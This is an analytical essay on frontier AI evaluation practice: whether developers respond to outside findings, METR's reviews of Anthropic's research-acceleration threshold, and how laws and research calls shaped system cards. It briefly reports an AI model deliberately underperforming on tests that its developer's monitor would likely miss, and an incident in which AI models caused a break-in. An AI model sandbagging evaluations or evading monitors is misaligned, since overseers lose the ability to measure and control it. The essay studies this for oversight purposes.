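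Some of the pessimism proved justified in 2026. METR based its section of the Mythos 5.2 card on an early version of the model, and specialists also did most of their testing for Mythos 5.1 on an earlier version. Anthropic withholds much of its data on the pace of its research. But the leading cards have not become vaguer overall. OpenAI reported that its own monitor would probably miss Astra deliberately underperforming on a test, which a company set on reassuring the public would have left out. The forecast of deliberate misleading is the hardest to check, because a card that successfully misled readers would look like an ordinary reassuring one.

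Close scrutiny would make decline harder to hide, but it can backfire. Because a long, candid card gives critics dozens of faults to write about, the company that published it may get all the bad publicity, while companies that publish nothing get none. Its lawyers would then have a good argument for a shorter card next time. Critics can reduce this risk by asking rivals the same question. For instance, when one developer admits to a mistake in training, a critic can ask in the same article whether the others have made it too, and name those that don't reply.

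## Whether developers acted on outside findings

Audits and indexes count what a developer discloses, not what it does after an outsider finds a fault. A company can publish an evaluator's summary in full without changing anything, or fix the problem within a week without ever mentioning it.

### What happened to 179 findings

In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published on 18 November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues tried to count developers' responses to outside findings. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

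Most of those findings didn't call for a response from any particular company, so the researchers kept only the 211 that were adverse, came from tests, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might be a credible safety hazard under developers' own published safety frameworks. The last condition is fair to the companies because it holds them only to dangers that the industry says it takes seriously. The researchers then applied criteria for significant risk that they had set beforehand, which left 179 findings.

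They found no adequate public response for 154 of the 179, or 86%. An adequate response had to be a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. It also had to be proportionate to the risk, and the company had to document it publicly and attribute it explicitly.

Suppose a tester shows that a certain phrasing gets a model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus. If the developer announces a new filter and credits the tester, that counts. Thanking the tester and promising to look into the problem doesn't count, because nothing specific has changed. Training the weakness out of the next model without comment doesn't count either, although the public is just as safe as if the developer had announced the fix.

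The 154 apparent failures, 86% of the 179 findings, may therefore include problems that companies fixed privately or without crediting anyone. Companies sometimes have good reasons to do this. Describing a repair can show attackers where to look, and a company whose own staff had already found the flaw may see no one to credit. For most of the 179 findings to have had a real response, about 65 of the 154 would have to be such fixes, which is possible but which outsiders cannot check.

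The count misses some successes. If a tester reports a flaw before release and the developer fixes it, the tester may have no adverse finding left to publish. Companies also had little time to respond to the findings from August 2026 before the study came out in November.

Whether a response is proportionate is a matter of judgement. A developer may think a narrow weakness in an old model deserves only a line in the next card, while the researchers expect a new safeguard. It may also think the tester got the result wrong, in which case the right response is to explain the error and change nothing. The 25 findings with an adequate response may not all be solved problems, since a company can document a safeguard that doesn't work.

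Casper and colleagues find limited public evidence that developers consistently respond to findings in ways that outsiders can attribute and verify. They also found responses from policymakers to 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one involved binding action. After comparing AI evaluators with oversight bodies in industries such as food, drugs and finance, they recommend formal procedures for responding to a finding, fixing the problem and checking the fix.

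### Two reviews that came with revisions

The study looks for changes to models and safeguards, but an evaluator can also find fault with a company's reasoning. The natural response is to rewrite the document that sets out that reasoning, which Anthropic has done to some extent.

In March 2026, METR (2026) published reviews of two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. The first review covered the 11 February version, and the second covered a revision that METR received on 3 March. METR described how its two reviews differed and expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the revision.

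In May, METR (2026) was blunter. It thought the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

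Anthropic's updated threshold for the automation of AI research took effect in July. It depends on how fast progress is, so the company can cross it while people are still doing much of the work. METR had raised this possibility in May. The timing is consistent with METR's review having prompted the change, but doesn't show that it did.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" has two parts, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities to progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The doubling must also plausibly come from AI automating the work rather than from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

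Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026. It kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but an outside analysis, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), noted that Anthropic was less confident in that rating because the models had saturated its best task-based tests. Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that claim to investors the same day.

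Anthropic was less sure in the private version, which it let METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration in that version was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

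"Not yet by a factor of 2" is technically true of an estimate of 1.97, but nobody can measure the pace of research to two decimal places, and a reader could as easily imagine 1.3. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. It could object only because it had seen the private version, since the public sentence doesn't indicate that the estimate was so close to 2.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

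METR was already investigating when the August report came out. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the investigation ran from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

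On 5 November METR published an estimate that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. The figure of 1.4 could mean that the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, which would make the recent rise look too steep. It could also mean that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR wrote that it would not be surprised if the true acceleration were nearer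 1.3 or 3.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, but thought that factors other than AI had probably mattered more in late 2025. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised this as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That is close, but it omits the restriction to well-specified tasks, and most real work has no predefined correct answers to check against.

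Cotra argues that for AI to double the pace of progress, it must multiply the value of researchers' labour by much more than two. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing power, so if AI improves only the algorithms, they must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, AI must multiply the value of labour by the square of that figure, or about four to nine. She puts the current figure at perhaps ten, because ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

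Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold boost, close to Cotra's figure. But METR warned about self-reports of this kind in May, so the match is weak support. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

### The missing evidence

Anthropic redacted most of METR's key evidence. METR quotes the reason: the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." The reason is serious because a detailed account of how one company doubled its pace could help others do the same, and METR worries that progress is getting too fast to manage.

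METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI), Mowshowitz (2026) thinks METR has a stronger case than the one it was allowed to publish. That may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary.

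Two weeks earlier, METR had published a review of another part of the August report under terms that look more restrictive. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto the whole review or redact any of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But that review was lightweight and drew only on Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic had far more to remove in November because that team saw much more material.

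METR published a second document on 5 November, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR judged that the August report had understated the acceleration. It agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. After comparing METR's assessment with Anthropic's policy, Cotra wrote that the threshold "has already been crossed".

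### From "not triggered" to "met" in a day

Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, so it was also describing its risks to investors. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported on 3 November that an amended filing contained new text on AI safety. Cotra quotes a statement about the threshold from Anthropic's filing that week, and the table lists it with the company's other statements.

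| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| July | Claude Opus 5 card | Below the threshold, with no sustained doubling of the pace |
| 14 August | Public risk report | Significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5 card | A speed-up of at least 1.5 times, as Mowshowitz reports it |
| Early November | Securities filing | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
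| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 card | Threshold not triggered |
| 10 November | Amended securities filing | Threshold met |

Mowshowitz objected to the decision in the card, which came four days after METR's estimate. The next day, Anthropic said in its amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

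So Anthropic's published position did change, and anyone who relied on the card for that position was out of date within a day. The card and the filing may contradict each other less than their dates suggest, because a card covers one model and takes weeks to prepare. The observations in METR's section of the card were nearly seven weeks old. But Anthropic's threshold counts expected progress as well as observed progress, and the company's expectations are unlikely to have changed in a day.

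Whether Anthropic had to concede the point depends on how the threshold is read. On a strict reading, AI must cause the whole doubling, and Anthropic was still short. If AI accounts for 80% of an acceleration to 1.9 times the old rate, AI alone would have raised the pace to only about 1.7 times that rate. Cotra's reading requires only that overall progress has doubled and that AI is a plausible cause, and METR's central estimate is very close to a doubling. The confidence interval includes values above and below a doubling, and METR's baseline period may not be the one Anthropic's policy calls for.

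The conclusion that the threshold has been met is harder to reject when the threshold also covers expected progress. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. A company already near 1.9 that expects better models soon should expect to pass 2, and Anthropic relied on this reasoning. This also let it declare the threshold met without accepting METR's view that the July models had plausibly crossed it, and without withdrawing what it had published in August.

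METR may have influenced the decision. Anthropic had to read METR's report before 5 November to redact it, and the "may imminently meet" statement dates from the same week. But Anthropic's private estimate had been close to two since August, and it was about to release a stronger model, so it could have reached the same position without METR. Its stated reason doesn't show whether METR influenced it, although the "overall rate of progress" it cited is close to what METR had set out to measure.

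### A response that wouldn't count

METR's November finding came too late for the Belfer Center's sample. Even if it had been included, Anthropic's declaration on 10 November that a threshold had been met would not have counted as an adequate response, because it was not a model change, a safeguard or an access restriction, and Anthropic did not attribute it to an outside finding. Yet Anthropic had changed its public position on one of the most important questions in its safety policy five days after an evaluator challenged it. The researchers' strict definition excludes such changes, but a looser one would give companies credit for announcements that do not improve safety.

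The Mythos 5.2 card would score well on most checklist questions about outside testing because it includes METR's summary, regardless of what Anthropic then decided about the threshold. A developer whose card has little detail may still have fixed every flaw its testers found.

Developers could show much of this by including in each card a short list of the significant outside findings since the last one. Beside each finding, the company would state what it had changed or why it disagreed. It could describe a sensitive fix in general terms and have the tester confirm that the fix worked. OpenAI already logs corrections to its own scores at the top of the Astra card, so developers could adapt an existing format.

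## Whether the calls caused the changes

In 2026, developers' cards contain more of what the researchers asked for than they did in 2023, but that comparison can't show that the researchers were the reason. In the same three years, California, New York and Illinois passed laws on frontier AI, the European Union's rules took effect, and models began to cross danger thresholds. All four developers could also read the calls, so none of them can serve as a comparison group. Measuring the calls' effect would require knowing what Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, for example, would have looked like if nobody had written them, and nobody can observe that. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* uses simulation partly because such questions are so hard to study with real data.

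Three imperfect tests can still narrow the answer. The first is whether the practice began after the call. A call can't have caused a practice that a developer already followed, but a later change may have had another cause.

Another sign of influence is that the developer cites the call or its authors, or uses a method peculiar to it. A system card is not an academic paper, so a missing citation is weak evidence against influence. Using a distinctive method is stronger evidence of influence. Any statistician could suggest error bars, but a developer that suddenly grouped its biology questions by laboratory procedure and reported clustered standard errors would probably have read Miller.

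The last test compares developers by their exposure to the calls. If the calls caused the changes, developers with closer ties to a call should have changed more. Similarly, doctors became more confident that smoking causes lung cancer when they found that heavier smokers got it more often.

### The tests applied to four recommendations

Miller's paper of November 2024 can't have prompted Meta to start reporting uncertainty, because Meta had already given intervals for its Llama 2 preference study in 2023 and for Llama 3 earlier in 2024. Anthropic's interval for its capability index and OpenAI's intervals for jailbreak tests came after the paper, so it could have influenced them. But Anthropic calculated its interval by recomputing the index on random subsets of benchmarks, which is not one of the methods Miller recommends.

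The exposure test gives weaker evidence that Miller's paper caused changes. Miller worked at Anthropic, so Anthropic should have been the first to report confidence intervals. But about half a year after he published, Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro included labelled confidence intervals for its virology results, while Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 had none for its biology benchmarks. By 2026 Anthropic published more intervals than OpenAI did, but it still left them out of the summary table for Opus 5, the kind of table Miller had criticized.

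Developers' descriptions of elicitation improved slowly after Apollo's post of January 2024. About fifteen months later, none of the three reports in the STREAM audit fully described elicitation for any biology benchmark. By July 2026, Anthropic was publishing the attempts, hours and tokens for its RNA-design test. Most of the improvement therefore came after the middle of 2025, when developers had newer reasons to improve. Contact with Apollo doesn't support the case for its influence either. Apollo tested GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's card includes its findings, yet Anthropic describes its own elicitation more fully. OpenAI's playbook shows that the company knew of the idea, although it addressed its advice to outsiders.

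Anthropic and OpenAI published thresholds in their first safety frameworks in 2023, before the AI Security Institute asked in 2024 for thresholds to be set in advance. OpenAI had scores that would cause concern for internal use in 2025, and first published them in the Astra card in 2026. Between the institute's request and that card, critics complained about OpenAI's reports by name, and their complaints are at least as likely to have caused the change. The institute also works with Anthropic, which says in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that the relationship allows "ongoing testing of our systems". Yet Anthropic is less clear than OpenAI about which results would change its biology decisions.

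Outside testing began before the calls, so they cannot have started it. ARC tested GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, ten months before Apollo's post. On 8 March 2023 Anthropic announced that it planned "to allow an independent, external organization to evaluate both our model's capabilities and safety", according to a forum question, *Has Anthropic already made the externally legible* (2024). By May 2024, METR seemed to have had no special access to new models for about a year, so the first call did not quickly improve access.

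The calls might still have influenced the terms of access. Some testers now get a model without safeguards, as the institute asked. The exposure test can't show whether the calls led to this, because the causation can also run the other way. A developer that lets the institute's testers in will hear more of the institute's advice as a result.

### Authors on both sides

Exposure is also a doubtful test because Anthropic may have already cared about measurement, which could explain both why it employed someone like Miller and why it prints more intervals than OpenAI. In that case, it would have printed the intervals even without the paper.

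Anthropic was making similar requests before any of the four calls. In its *AI Accountability Policy Comment*, sent to a US government agency in June 2023, it wrote that no "robust and comprehensive process" existed for evaluating advanced AI systems. It saw the agency's inquiry as a chance to develop effective evaluations, define best practices and build a framework for auditing. In *Evaluating AI systems*, Anthropic raised a construct validity problem with one of its own tests, describing the results as "technically unbiased" but "completely useless", and warned that anyone can read too much into a score.

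The calls came only partly from outside scientists pressing reluctant companies. Miller and some of Weidinger's co-authors worked for developers. Miller could have persuaded colleagues in conversation, which would have been easier than doing so through a paper and would have left no citation. Apollo and METR test the models of companies whose methods they criticise.

STREAM, the reporting checklist of August 2025, was also shaped by both developers and outsiders. McCaslin and colleagues include two people from METR and two from SecureBio, both of which test models for developers, and the team consulted experts from AI companies. The companies therefore had a say in what the checklist would require of them. Their low scores in the later audit suggest that this didn't make the requirements easy to meet.

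The people who drafted the rules come from the same small field. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists Markus Anderljung and Anka Reuel among the vice-chairs who led the drafting. Both later co-wrote the proposal for embedded assessments with Charnock, and Reuel also worked on the database of 100,000 evaluation results. Rishi Bommasani co-wrote both the paper by Weidinger and colleagues and STREAM. When the same people write papers, draft rules and design audits, they can carry an idea from one to the next without anyone recording its source.

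### What the rules require, and who gets to read the results

Laws are the most obvious alternative explanation for the changes. Their effect on published cards depends on what they require developers to do and who receives the information.

| Rule or guidance | Dates | What it covers | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Published 10 July 2025; the underlying duties began on 2 August 2025, with enforcement planned from 2 August 2026 | Scientific quality of tests, elicitation, independent outside evaluators | The full framework and report go to the EU's AI Office |
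| California SB 53 | Enacted 29 September 2025 | A safety framework, and summaries of risk assessments and outside involvement | The public; risk summaries on internal use go only to the state |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026; in force January 2027; audits from January 2028 | Much the same, plus a yearly independent audit | The public, including a redacted audit report; risk summaries on internal use go only to the state |
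| NIST AI 800-2 | Draft, 2026 | Advice from the US standards agency on automated benchmarks | No reporting duty |
| Best practice of the international network of AI institutes | July 2026 | Advice to third-party evaluators on automated tests | No reporting duty |

The European Code sets the strictest requirements for the tests themselves. Companies sign it voluntarily, as one way to comply with binding duties in the AI Act. Its third appendix requires elicitation to be at least state of the art. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises this as requiring testers to match both the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the way customers are expected to use it.

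Signatories must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, with two exceptions. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a company can go without these evaluators if its model is already proven to be comparably safe, or if the company can't find any after reasonable efforts. The second exception could matter a good deal, because few organisations can do this work.

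The Code also covers forecasting, which Apollo had asked for. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached, and justify the estimate. But the company sends this estimate to the AI Office as part of a document, under rules that protect confidential information.

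California requires developers to publish their transparency reports on their own websites, whereas the European disclosures go to regulators (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). The public report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A system card that contains this information satisfies the requirement.

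The act's reporting section, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), doesn't require confidence intervals, elicitation settings or evidence that a test measures the right ability. The act requires a developer to say how far outsiders were involved, but a developer could lawfully report that none were. It encourages but doesn't require developers to match industry best practice.

The strictest rules about testing therefore produce documents that go to a regulator, while the rules that require public documents contain little detail on how to test. That makes law a poor direct explanation for the new detail in the cards, but an indirect explanation is more plausible. A company that has to describe its elicitation for the AI Office has already collected the settings and can add them to its card with little extra work. This would fit both the timing of the improvement and the sections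 on elicitation in Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon. Anthropic also names the California act and the European Code among the rules it has to satisfy, which is the kind of acknowledgement that would count under the second test.

The Illinois audits start too late to have caused changes in the 2026 cards, except among companies preparing early. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers consider a trial audit before the real one. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* addresses independence, the aspect of outside testing that has changed least since 2023. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must describe its methods, the information it reviewed and how it handles conflicts of interest.

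However, the auditor checks whether the company has complied with the act, which includes following its own published framework. A company could pass the audit with a biology test that measures the wrong ability. The fines are also small. The maximum for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that just meets the law's $500 million threshold. Developers may worry more about having to publish an unfavourable audit than about the fine.

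Companies also influenced lawmakers. California's legislature wrote in SB 53 that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as a best practice, but that not all of them reported enough. The California State Assembly traces the bill to a working group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened after vetoing a stronger bill, SB 1047. The California Legislature lists three advocacy groups as sponsors of SB 53: Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project. For the leading companies, the act made an existing practice mandatory. It may have more effect on companies that published little, and on any leading company tempted to go back to publishing less. The first extensively documented Grok model came out in August 2026, eleven months after California enacted the law, though xAI had other reasons to catch up.

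Industry guidance is harder to treat as a separate cause, because it describes what the companies already do or are considering. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) came out less than a month after the European Code. It explains construct validity well, saying for example that a reviewer should ask whether a "capture the flag" hacking exercise tests real offensive ability or only skill at puzzles. It also says that replication is helpful when a model falls just below a danger threshold, and that outside assessment is particularly valuable for models near one.

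All this is close to what the researchers wanted, but the forum presents it as emerging practice "rather than prescribed standards". Its members kept similar discretion in their own policies. Charnock and colleagues quote OpenAI's promise to use independent evaluators "when available and feasible", while Anthropic and Google promise outside evaluation "as appropriate".

### Stronger models and a bad summer

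Rising capability explains better than either the calls or the laws why sections on dangerous capabilities changed far more than ordinary benchmark tables. Miller's main targets were the benchmark tables, and adding a standard error to them would be among the easiest changes anyone asked for. Yet OpenAI's launch tables in 2026 have the same format as in 2023. In 2023 a developer could write a few paragraphs saying that its model was not very dangerous. Once models outscored virologists, that was no longer enough, and a company had to explain why it could release its model.

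Greater capability creates a need for better evidence but doesn't ensure that developers publish it. DeepSeek and Moonshot also have strong models, and the Future of Life Institute's experts gave DeepSeek an F for risk assessment. Astra's biology scores had no error bars, even though some were close to a threshold. Competition probably helps explain why launch tables haven't changed, since a company gains little by pointing out that its half-point lead may be due to chance.

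The events of 2026 matter more for outside access. METR ran its pilot at Anthropic in March, the Hugging Face break-in happened in July, and the promises of wider access followed. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman then made a similar commitment, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support.

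The pilot came before the break-in, so the break-in can't be why Anthropic first let an evaluator inside. The break-in and competition are better explanations for what came next, when one visitor became a standing team of six. It would have been awkward for OpenAI to refuse what Anthropic had just offered, particularly after OpenAI's own models had caused the incident. The AI Security Institute's 2024 post is a weaker explanation, because the Institute asked for deeper access to the model but not for evaluators to work on site.

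### How far the wording travelled

The calls could have influenced what companies published even if governments, incidents and stronger models were what made them publish more. Researchers would already have worked out what a good report should contain. If so, some of their language should appear in the rules.

The closest match is with a paper outside the four calls. In November 2024 Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024), three fellows at the research organisation RAND, proposed four qualities that evaluations under the EU's AI Act should have: internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and portability. A result has internal validity if it is sound within the test, and external validity if it holds outside it. The European Code, published eight months later, requires the first three qualities. In November 2025 METR (2025) included the same three in a template safety framework for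 developers, which it based on the Code and SB 53.

The phrase may have moved from the paper to a regulation to a document that companies can copy, all within a year. The Code's drafters may also have had the words in mind already, since internal and external validity are standard terms in the social sciences and the Commission had appointed the drafters about a month before the paper appeared. The matching wording therefore doesn't show whether they took it from the paper.

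The Code's wording is less close to the AI Security Institute's, but the ideas they share are more specific to AI. In 2024 the institute asked for a version of the model without safeguards, and for tests built around a particular kind of attacker. The Code's provisions on outside evaluators list access to the model versions with the fewest safety mitigations, and its elicitation rule refers to the abilities of potential misuse actors. Neither idea comes from a general textbook, and the drafters certainly knew the institute, because their published statement cites it as an example of how a government can recruit technical experts. However, other people had asked for similar access, including Stein-Perlman in his post of May 2024, so the provisions can't be credited to the institute alone.

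The clearest traces of the calls are in non-binding guidance. In July 2026 the international network of institutes from nine countries and the European Union completed its first best-practice document. The AI Security Institute, a member of the network, describes the launch in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, tells evaluators to report standard errors or other measures of uncertainty, run several trials per question, and use a power analysis to decide how many questions they need. It also tells them to define the construct in advance and record which elicitation settings they tried and discarded. These instructions cover a large part of the four calls.

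The document's bibliography omits Miller's paper and Apollo's post. It includes the paper by Weidinger and colleagues, and at least five of that paper's ten authors also appear on other works in the list. The document defines preregistration as approving the experiments and draft reports before testers start work on the model, which closely follows what the AI Security Institute wrote in 2024. This is the closest match to the wording of any of the calls, but the institute helped to produce the document, so the match shows only that the institute's own advice was kept.

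Even if the network's influence on developers could be fully traced, it would explain little about the 2026 cards. The network wrote for third-party evaluators, not developers, and left out tests of AI agents, uplift trials with people, and the interpretation of results, on which many of the hardest decisions depend. It finished writing in the same month that Anthropic published the Opus 5 card.

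The reporting sections of the California and Illinois acts don't use the calls' technical vocabulary. The contents of an Illinois audit report, such as conflicts of interest and the information the auditors saw, do resemble what Staufer and colleagues had asked for in *Audit Cards*. But the act also refers to "generally accepted auditing standards", so its drafters could just as easily have taken these items from financial auditing.

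STREAM is a more likely way for the calls to have influenced the companies. McCaslin and colleagues cite both Apollo and Weidinger and colleagues when describing the weaknesses of current evaluations, so the checklist's link to the calls is documented. The companies' safety teams then received the auditors' verdicts on the 2025 reports and could see, item by item, what their own reports lacked.

By 2026 Anthropic had largely supplied the account of elicitation that the auditors found missing, at least for its RNA test, and OpenAI had published cut-offs relevant to what would change its conclusions. But Anthropic still gave no sample question for the RNA test, which the auditors had also wanted, so if it was working from the audit, it followed only part of it. The European Code also made elicitation a legal concern in the same summer as the audit, so we can't separate their effects by timing.

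The mixed account is therefore most convincing for elicitation, where researchers had described what to disclose, a checklist had turned their advice into questions, and European rules gave companies a reason to collect the answers. The calls probably had an indirect influence, which took more than a year to appear. By contrast, the headline tables still don't have error bars. Miller had made them easy to add, but neither the California nor the Illinois act requires a confidence interval.
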